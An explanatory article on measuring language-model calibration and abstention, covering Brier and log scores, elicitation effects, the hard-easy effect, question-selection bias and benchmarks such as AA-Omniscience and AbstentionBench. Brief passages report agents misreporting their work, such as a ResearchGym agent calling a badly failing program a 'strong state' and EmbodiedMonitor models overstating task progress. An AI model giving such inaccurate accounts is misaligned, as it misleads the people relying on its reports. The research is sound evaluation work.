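The model's choice of *q* affects only the term (*q* − *p*)², which is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so honest reporting is the single best strategy.

Squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, its expected value would be *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so training a model on that score would teach it to exaggerate. ECE is not proper either. C could state 70% on every question and keep its ECE of 0, even though its stated confidence would no longer show which answers were doubtful. Its Brier score, however, would rise from 0.15 to 0.21.

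### Splitting the Brier score

The algebra of the proof also shows what a Brier score consists of. Take all the answers to which a model gives the same confidence *q*, and let *a* be the share of them that are right. Their average penalty is (*q* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*). Averaging over all levels of confidence, and writing *ā* for overall accuracy, gives

Brier score = mean of (*q* − *a*)² − mean of (*a* − *ā*)² + *ā*(1 − *ā*).

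The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each level of confidence departs from overall accuracy, and a high value lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers are right.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
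|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.79 |
| D | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.79 |

Uncertainty is the score a model would get by stating its overall accuracy every time, as B does. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats it as the benchmark a useful forecast has to beat. By that standard, C's percentages are useful, but A's and D's are worse than a constant 70%, even though D discriminates well. Uncertainty depends on accuracy, so a model's Brier score can also improve just because the questions were easier. This problem grows as accuracy approaches 100%.

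Lane doubts that the split is much use for modern algorithms, because their probabilities are rarely identical. If every answer has its own level of confidence, *a* is always 0 or 1 and reliability equals the whole score. Lane adds that the split suits human forecasters, who tend to use round numbers. Going by Dai and Wang's results, language models that state a percentage also tend to use round numbers.

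Resin's case study shows what can go wrong when researchers look only at calibration error. Resin re-examined a published method that recalibrates image classifiers by replacing each probability with the frequency observed for similar probabilities. Its inventors had judged it the best of several methods by calibration error. When Resin applied it to seven classifiers that sort images into 100 categories, the miscalibration term fell by more than 90%, but resolution fell by more than 80%. The Brier score rose to more than two and a half times its original value, and accuracy dropped from 77.5% to 48.3%.

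### Log scoring and confident errors

The log score, another strictly proper rule, gives a penalty of −ln *c* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, where *c* is the stated confidence. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) showed that every strictly proper score splits into terms like those of the Brier score, so the log score also reflects both calibration and discrimination. It ranks the first three models in the same order, with A at 0.76, B at 0.61 and C at 0.46. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident errors.

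| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier penalty is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the penalty can never exceed 1. Raising confidence in a wrong answer from 90% to 99% increases it only from 0.81 to 0.98. The log penalty for a wrong answer is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to being wrong. It rises by about 2.3 each time that probability falls by a factor of ten, and it is infinite if the probability is zero.

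This makes the log score awkward for language models, which often report 100% confidence. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was wrong on about a fifth of those, so its log score would be infinite. A researcher can cap confidence just below 100%, but the result then depends on the cap, since the penalty for an error is 4.6 with a cap of 99% and 9.2 with a cap of 99.99%. Lane also warns about mistakes in the answer key. If a model answered a question correctly at 99.99% confidence but the key marked it wrong, the penalty would be larger than for seven of B's real errors combined. The Brier score is safer when the key may contain mistakes. The log score makes more sense where a confident error would do far more damage than a hesitant one.

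### How the way of asking changes the score

The same model can look well or badly calibrated depending on how researchers ask for its confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares three ways of measuring a model's confidence in each option of a multiple-choice question. The first is the probability the model gives to the word "true" when asked whether the option is correct. The second is a percentage the model states. The third is the model's choice from seven phrases, ranging from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted into evenly spaced numbers. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.11 with the probability of "true", 0.41 with percentages and 0.45 with phrases.

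The format of the question also affects ECE. Chhikara gave GPT-4o the SimpleQA questions, first on their own and then with one correct and three false options. ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037, but accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, which is enough to close most of the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the model's confidence stayed the same. On the easier TriviaQA questions, the options raised accuracy from 90% to 96%, and ECE rose slightly, from 0.071 to 0.083.

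Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested whether producing an answer makes a model more confident. In their method, answer-free confidence estimation, they show the model ten questions and ask how many it could answer correctly, from 0 to 10, then request the answers in a separate prompt. They compared this with asking for a percentage confidence alongside each answer, and with a quiz in which the model answered ten questions and then estimated how many it got right. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. The figures below are ECE, averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level.

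| Model | Percentage with each answer | Quiz: answers, then a count | Count without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |

The quiz is the fairer comparison because it also requires one count per ten questions. Compared with the quiz, leaving out the answers still lowered ECE by about a quarter for GPT-4o and by nearly two thirds for Claude. Xu and colleagues suggest that generating an answer takes up the model's attention, so it defaults to a standard level of confidence, but they have not tested this explanation.

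Part of the gain probably comes from lower confidence on all questions, which improves calibration on hard questions and worsens it on easy ones. In college biology, where Claude and Llama got about 90% right, ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.171 for Claude and from 0.014 to 0.171 for Llama. On 100 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o's average confidence fell from 87% with ordinary prompting to 25% when it rated its confidence without answering. Its accuracy in the answer-free test was 36%, so it went from severe overconfidence to underconfidence. The paper's reported ECE of 0.06 for that test cannot be right, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which here is 0.11.

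A count also gives no information about individual answers. If a model expects to get six out of ten questions right and does, its estimate is perfect, but the user still doesn't know which four answers are wrong.

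## How overconfident models are, and how difficulty changes the result

Measured overconfidence depends heavily on how hard the questions are. The eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident by 9 percentage points on average, but underconfident on the easiest sets of questions. The researchers preregistered a set of analyses, but decided to compare the question sets by difficulty only after seeing the results. The figures below are averages over the eleven models, calculated from each model's published results.

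| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (multiple-choice science) | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam) | 59% | 84% | +25 points |

The average for the logic puzzles combines two very different groups of models. Four got at least 95% right, and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. On the same puzzles, Llama 3.1 70B looked badly overconfident, stating 90% confidence and getting 38% right, while GPT-o3 looked underconfident, stating 82% and getting 97% right. These figures cover 86 of the original 230 puzzles because the researchers kept only those to which every model gave a usable response.

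### Varying difficulty alone

Logic puzzles and reading comprehension differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, which varies the difficulty of a single kind of question. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A 20-year margin makes the question easy, especially if the person has already reached 80, and a 1-year margin makes it very hard.

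US life tables show how likely each guess is to be right. If the model guesses age *k* with a margin of *r* years, the probability is

P(*k*, *r*) = Σ *Sᵢ* × *qᵢ*, for every age *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*,

where *Sᵢ* is the probability that the person survives to age *i* and *qᵢ* the probability of dying at that age after reaching it. The researchers compare this figure with the model's stated confidence, so they don't need to know when any particular person died.

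Ten of the eleven models guessed nearly as well as possible, scoring between 53% and 55% when the best possible guesses would have had a 56.8% chance of being right on average. The models' stated confidence was much less accurate. With the 1-year margin, they stated 34.2% confidence on average when the true chance of being right was 9.6%. With the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5% when the true chance was 92.0%. Between the two margins, the true chance rose by 82 points, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

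This pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones is called the hard-easy effect. Psychologists described it in people in the 1970s.

Overconfidence grew much more slowly with difficulty in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On a scale where 0 means that confidence follows difficulty closely and 1 means that it doesn't change at all, the five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the six others 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence hardly varied with difficulty.

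Some reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' written reasoning, and it found strong signs of memorisation in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it found them in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 responses, and that model also had a low score of 0.18, so memorisation probably doesn't fully explain the low scores. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones.

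### Do weaker models overestimate themselves more?

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of the least skilled people to overestimate themselves the most. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar pattern in four models. They asked each model 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks, for a total of 24,000 trials, and had it give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer.

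| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 0.272 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 0.726 |

Kimi K2's expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.726 is very high, but its measured accuracy looks wrong. It scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, where the model picks one of four endings for a passage. Random guessing would score about 25%, so ignorance alone can't explain such a low score over 1,500 questions. A fault in how the software read or graded the answers seems more likely.

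The paper's figures for the spread of confidence also contain errors. It gives Claude Haiku 4.5's scores a standard deviation of 41.0, but numbers between 0 and 100 that average 86 can't have a standard deviation above about 35. Ghosh and Panday use this spread as evidence that Claude adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the question, so the mistake weakens their argument.

When Kimi K2 is excluded, the results show little sign of a Dunning-Kruger effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model but had a higher calibration error than Claude. The results do show that confidence can stay almost constant while accuracy changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 99.9% confidence on both science questions, where it got 92.0% right, and trivia, where it got 60.3% right. If two models always state 99% confidence, the weaker one will be more overconfident simply because it makes more mistakes.

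*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) also treats overconfidence as varying with the task. The study's main models answered 16% to 29% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, and all of them were overconfident.

### Predicting success on coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. All of the models were overconfident. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. The researchers turned off extended reasoning because a model might otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

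In another experiment, the researchers offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed, and it learned the result before the next offer. They chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of solving each one, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Claude had become more cautious and so turned down the tasks that looked least promising, but it was no better at telling which tasks it could solve. No model lowered its average estimate to 50%, even after repeated failures.

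Barkan and colleagues also followed ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, through 499 longer programming tasks and asked for a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others, so their advantage on LifeEval doesn't seem to carry over to long tasks.

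Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found large gaps in later models too. They picked 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems. After a model wrote its solution, another copy of the model reviewed the code and estimated the probability that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
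| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

When the researchers asked for estimates partway through the work, confidence usually fell as the model progressed. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was 17%, below its true success rate. But confidence fell by similar amounts whether the attempt later succeeded or failed, so the drop was little help in spotting failures.

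Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful solutions and 12 on failed ones, so the instruction made it more pessimistic without making it better at spotting failures. Claude's fell by 8 points on successful solutions and 16 on failed ones, which would mean it got better at spotting failures, but with only 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

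An agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) can also ignore evidence that its work is going badly. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research problems, one agent described its program as in a "strong state" when the program scored about 17 and the existing method scored 3,395.

### Confidence that rises under opposition

In a debate with one winner, the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, used this to measure overconfidence without deciding who had won. They ran 60 debates on public policy between pairs drawn from ten models. After each of three speeches, each model privately rated its chance of winning with a bet from 0 to 100.

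Well-calibrated debaters would put their chance of winning at 50% on average. The models averaged 72.9% after their opening speeches and 83.3% after their last ones, even though they had read their opponent's arguments in between. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or more. Confidence also rose when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the researchers told them their chance was exactly 50%, their confidence still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

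The models were prompted to think of their bets as dollar amounts. This may have inflated the figures, since someone with a 60% chance of winning might reasonably bet more than $60, but it doesn't easily explain why the bets grew during the debate. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, which newer models have replaced. For comparison, Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which human college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average.

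### Results from late 2026

The most recent of these measurements, *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models controlled a figure in a simulated home and attempted 100 tasks, such as finding and eating some bread. At each step, the model reported which parts of the task it had completed and how confident it was that the report was exactly right. The researchers sometimes interfered, for example by making the figure drop what it was holding.

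All eight models were generally overconfident. Keeping track of progress became harder as a task went on, because the model had to separate completed parts from unfinished ones. Seven models lowered their confidence in the later stages, but by less than their accuracy fell. Gemini's average confidence stayed between 96.2% and 96.9% throughout. By the late stage, the models overestimated how much of the task they had completed by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points.

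In one task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash picked up a mop and correctly reported progress with 99% confidence. The researchers then made it drop the mop, and it reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed. After models wrongly reported progress, they tended to become more confident that they would finish the task.

However, several models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, were underconfident when they reported that a step had changed nothing. These reports were more reliable than claims of progress. All eight models were more confident on average in their correct reports than in their incorrect ones. Several of the eight are smaller, cheaper versions, so the results may not apply to their developers' most capable models.

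### Chatbots that change their answers

Chatbots don't usually give a confidence percentage with their answers. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, looks at these ordinary answers. The charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then graded the responses to 22 of the questions on whether they were accurate, up to date, consistent, politically balanced and open about uncertainty.

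Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, or described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, a chatbot gave clearly inconsistent answers.

Full Fact did not collect confidence scores, so we can't tell from the report how overconfident the chatbots were. But repeating the questions revealed inconsistencies that someone who asks only once wouldn't see.

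### A real failure to notice difficulty

The hard-easy effect may occur because models can't reliably distinguish hard questions from easy ones. A model that can't distinguish them at all will give similar confidence ratings for both, which may be too high for the hard questions and too low for the easy ones. A model that can partly distinguish them will show a weaker version of the same pattern.

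LifeEval is good evidence for this explanation because its questions state the margin of error. Guessing within one year is harder than guessing within twenty, but the models didn't adjust their confidence enough. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, also supports it. The models' difficulty ratings identified the very hardest problems, but on the rest they hardly matched how often the models succeeded. Adding misleading information to a problem did the most damage when the model had rated that problem as easy.

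Michael and colleagues suggest that the effect arises because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Random errors in confidence would mostly cancel out in an average over many questions, but not near the ends of the scale. If a model's true chance of being right is 10%, it can overstate that chance by up to 90 percentage points but understate it by only 10. Noise could therefore account for some of the effect. But the effect is avoidable, since several reasoning models showed very little of it.

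### Keeping only the questions that models miss

The way researchers choose questions can also produce a hard-easy effect in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose such a model answers 1,000 questions, each with 80% confidence, and gets 800 right and 200 wrong. If a researcher builds a test from the 200 it missed, the model will have 80% confidence and 0% accuracy on that test. It will appear overconfident by 80 percentage points, although its confidence matched its accuracy on the original 1,000 questions.

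The same thing happens if the researcher keeps all 1,000 questions but labels the 200 misses "hard" and the other 800 "easy". The model is overconfident by 80 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 20 on the easy ones. Better estimates of difficulty could not have prevented this, because the labels depend on which answers were wrong.

A test built from one model's mistakes can also make a different model look overconfident. Suppose a second model is also perfectly calibrated, states 80% confidence on all 1,000 questions and misses 200. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, it will miss about 40 of the 200 selected questions, so its accuracy on the test is about 80% and it still looks well calibrated. But models often learn from similar text and may share misconceptions. If the second model misses 100 of the selected questions, its accuracy on the test is 50%, and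 it appears overconfident by 30 points.

A high calibration error on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model is overconfident on ordinary questions. This applies to Humanity's Last Exam, which kept questions that leading models had failed. Selecting questions this way also makes comparisons between models unfair, because the models used for the selection are at a disadvantage.

The bias toward overconfidence may fade when much better models take the test. HellaSwag's makers chose wrong endings that would fool the language models of 2019, but Ghosh and Panday found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was underconfident on it, with 74.0% confidence and 82.9% accuracy.

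The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues may have a milder form of the problem, since they chose tasks based on whether the model could solve them. A calibrated model that could solve 60% of the full collection, and gave 60% as its confidence on each task, would appear overconfident by 10 points on the first contract, while one that could solve only 40% would appear underconfident. The experiments that used nearly all the available tasks don't have this problem.

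### Tests that avoid the problem

Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing questions and grading their difficulty without looking at which ones the models get wrong. LifeEval grades difficulty using life tables. Yang and colleagues sorted their tasks by what they involved, from simple movements to jobs with several goals. Kaddour and colleagues drew their 100 tasks at random, and KalshiBench takes its questions from a prediction market. The debate study needs no measure of difficulty, because two opponents can't both have a 75% chance of winning.

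When a model's mistakes are the only practical guide to which questions are hard, test makers can keep a random sample of the questions it got right and give them extra weight. In the example of 1,000 questions, they might keep all 200 misses and 100 of the 800 correct answers. Without the extra weight, accuracy would be 33% and the model would appear overconfident by 47 points. If each correct answer counts eight times, accuracy returns to 80%, which matches the model's confidence.

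## How tests score the choice to answer or decline

Some tests score a model's choice to answer or decline and don't require a confidence percentage. They grade each response as correct, wrong or an abstention.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away *L* points for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

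*p* − *L*(1 − *p*).

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when this is positive. Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, or

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

Ordinary right-or-wrong grading, which rewards guessing, is the case where *L* is 0 and the threshold is 0 as well.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (*L*) | Answer when *p* exceeds | Average score for answering at *p* = 55% |
|---|---|---|
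| 1 | 50% | +0.10 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.50 |

A penalty of one point per wrong answer is lenient. If a model is correctly 55% sure of each of 1,000 answers and gives them all, it will get about 550 right and 450 wrong. It scores about 100 points more than it would by abstaining, even if it states every answer flatly and leaves readers to take about 450 falsehoods as fact. Adding "I'm only 55% sure" to each answer would remove the overconfidence but earn no extra points.

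A developer can also choose the threshold *t* first and then set the penalty to *t*/(1 − *t*). A model that should answer only when it is at least 95% sure needs a penalty of 19.

### SimpleQA's two ways of scoring

SimpleQA, OpenAI's 2024 test of short factual questions, sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. One of its measures is an F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With *N* questions, *A* attempts and *c* correct answers, the F-score is 2*c*/(*N* + *A*). Each additional attempt adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the answer is correct, so a guess raises the score on average when its chance of being correct is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% gains on average from any guess with a better than 20% chance of being correct.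 A model that knows less tends to have a lower F-score, so it can gain from guesses that are even less likely to be correct.

The SimpleQA paper also suggested averaging the points over all questions, with a chosen penalty for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adopted this suggestion and set the penalty at 1. The paper comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models.

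### How AA-Omniscience works

The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program running OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources such as official documentation. It then revised or discarded any that were ambiguous or depended too much on one document. The question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have several answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified.

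Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many developers and used the results to keep the test hard. As with Humanity's Last Exam, the share of wrong answers is therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot errs in everyday use. The researchers acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write the questions may also have skewed the results for OpenAI's models.

Models answer from memory, without web search. Their instructions are to give just the answer and to be clear if they don't know it, because that is better than getting it wrong. The instructions don't include the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. A model could reasonably follow them by declining whenever it was less than 90% sure, but it would lose points by declining questions it had a 50% to 90% chance of getting right.

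A second model, originally Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each response. When the question is the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong. A reply that the model isn't certain without checking a source counts as an abstention, and so does a hedged guess. In one example from the grader's instructions, a model replies that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment in philosophy, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reply scores 0, the same as "I don't know", even though the answer is Ginet and the guess might have helped the reader.

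For *N* questions, *c* right answers and *w* wrong ones, the two main measures are

net score = 100 × (*c* − *w*)/*N*

hallucination rate = *w*/(*N* − *c*).

The net score runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

### The first results

Of the 36 models tested in November 2025, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero. In the table below, the shares of wrong answers and the net scores marked "about" are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates. The hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

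| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 81% | about −10 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 made many more errors because it declined less often. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate but still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

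A program that answered every question with "I don't know" would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that a future version could cut the penalty to 0.5. That would lower the confidence at which answering scores better on average than declining from 50% to about 33%, so the test would reward some unhedged answers that are more likely wrong than right. The current ranking is still reasonable for someone who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, because for them 33 of the 36 models were no more useful on these questions than a program that always declined.

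### Low hallucination rates from models that say little

Consider two invented models that each face 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 79 | 10 | 11 | 69 | 48% |
| Second model | 8 | 7 | 85 | 1 | 8% |

The second model's hallucination rate is a sixth of the first model's, but its answers are wrong more often: 7 of 15 (47%), compared with 10 of 89 (11%) for the first model. Its hallucination rate is lower because the rate divides wrong answers by all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. That is 7 of 92 for the second model and 10 of 21 for the first.

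Giving more right answers can raise the hallucination rate. If the first model correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, it still makes 10 errors, but the number of questions it didn't answer correctly falls from 21 to 20, so its rate rises from 48% to 50%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a 10% weight in the company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, and gives one minus the hallucination rate a 5% weight. The extra right answer would lower the first model's combined contribution from 10.52 points to 10.50.

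The rate is more useful for comparing models with similar accuracy. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both got 39% right, so Grok 4's lower rate (64%, against 81% for GPT-5) shows that it gave fewer wrong answers.

### Results from late 2026

Models soon improved on the original questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led an older edition of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard with a net score of 33. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, later took the lead. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, it was the most accurate model tested but only 15th by hallucination rate.

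In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. It removed questions that no longer distinguished between models because they had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published from the first version. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. Because of these changes, most models score lower on the new set, and their scores are not comparable with the old ones. GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers.

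Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page, lists Claude Fable 5.2 first at its highest effort setting, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The 12-point difference implies that about 12% of its responses were wrong. That is roughly 57% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, gives similar rates for two new OpenAI models, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Fable 5.2. Rates this high would have been poor for the models of 2025, which failed on most of the questions, but for Fable 5.2 the rate amounts to about one wrong answer in every eight questions.

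Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates on the page, both 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. LFM3-1.7B has only 1.7 billion parameters, as its name indicates, so it can store far fewer facts than the leading models. Its 8% rate means it answered at most 8% of the questions wrongly, but it could have achieved this by declining nearly all of them, like the second invented model. The rate alone is no evidence that it can tell what it knows from what it doesn't.

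Gemini 4 also seems to lose some right answers in keeping its hallucination rates low. No Gemini model is in the top three by net score, and the third-highest net score on the page is 64. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% and a net score of 64 or less can have answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly, at least 13 points below Fable 5.2. If Gemini 4 Carbon is close to that limit, it answers fewer than 2% of the questions wrongly, and many people would prefer it to a model that answers more questions but makes several times as many errors.

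### Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how Mythos 5.1 and its predecessor, Mythos 5, reached nearly the same net score on the published AA-Omniscience questions in different ways. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, scored 0.57 out of a maximum of 1. This was slightly below Mythos 5, though within the margin of error, and above all other Claude models. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

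Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, but their net scores were nearly the same. Each right answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts one, so the additional answers were right about half the time.

With a different penalty, one model would be clearly ahead. Suppose Mythos 5.1 gave four more right answers and four more wrong answers per hundred questions than Mythos 5. It would score four points higher under ordinary grading, but eight points lower with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer. Someone brainstorming for a pub quiz might prefer Mythos 5.1, while someone checking a drug dose would be better off with Mythos 5.

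The change may well have made the model more overconfident. The test doesn't record a model's stated confidence, but models are asked for just the answer and hedged guesses count as abstentions, so most of the extra answers were probably stated without hedging. A reader couldn't have known that they were little better than coin flips.

The published set had only 600 questions, so chance could move a net score of 0.57 by at least 0.04 in either direction. The questions had also been online since November 2025, and Mythos 5.1's knowledge runs to June 2026, so its training data may have included some of the answers. That would raise its score without improving its judgement about when to decline.

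### Questions that have no answer

Every AA-Omniscience question has a correct answer, so a model that abstains always gives up some chance of a point. Real users also ask questions that nobody could answer as worded. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets to test whether models decline such questions. These questions may have unknown answers, leave out necessary details, rest on a false premise, or depend on personal opinion or outdated information.

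For a question with no answer, *p* is zero, so any penalty makes abstaining the better choice. The difficulty is recognising such questions. Suppose a model gets 80% of a certain kind of question right when an answer exists, but 40% of those questions have none. Its chance of being right is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, just below the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1. A model that doesn't account for unanswerable questions will estimate its chance at 80% and answer.

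Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 leading models and found that larger models were hardly any better at abstaining. Training models to reason at length made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the fields this training concentrates on. That training usually rewards a correct final answer, which an unsolvable problem doesn't have, so models may have had little practice at declining. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models carry internal information about whether a problem is solvable but don't use it to decline explicitly. If so, the problem is at least partly one of behaviour, which further training might fix more easily than a lack of knowledge. Both studies date from mid-2025, and newer models may do better.

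"I don't know" is often not the most helpful response to these questions. If someone asks when the bridge opened without naming a bridge, the model should ask which one they mean. If a question has a false premise, the model should say so. A test with a single grade for abstention scores these replies the same as a bare refusal.

### The cost of declining too often

A program that declined every question would get full marks on a test made up entirely of unanswerable questions, but it would be useless on ordinary ones. Under the scoring rule, a model that declines a question it would have answered correctly with probability *p* loses *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points on average. With a penalty of *L* = 1, a model that declines 100 questions it had a 90% chance of getting right loses about 80 points. Declining them doesn't raise its hallucination rate, and usually lowers it.

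How much caution is worthwhile depends on how many errors it prevents for each right answer it loses. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard in which the model abstains when two answers to the same question disagree. It reduced Gemini 3 Pro's right answers by about 10 percentage points and its wrong answers by about 19. The safeguard therefore improved the score whenever the penalty for a wrong answer was more than 10/19, or about 0.5, of the credit for a right one. For GPT-5, a penalty of 0.25 would have been enough.

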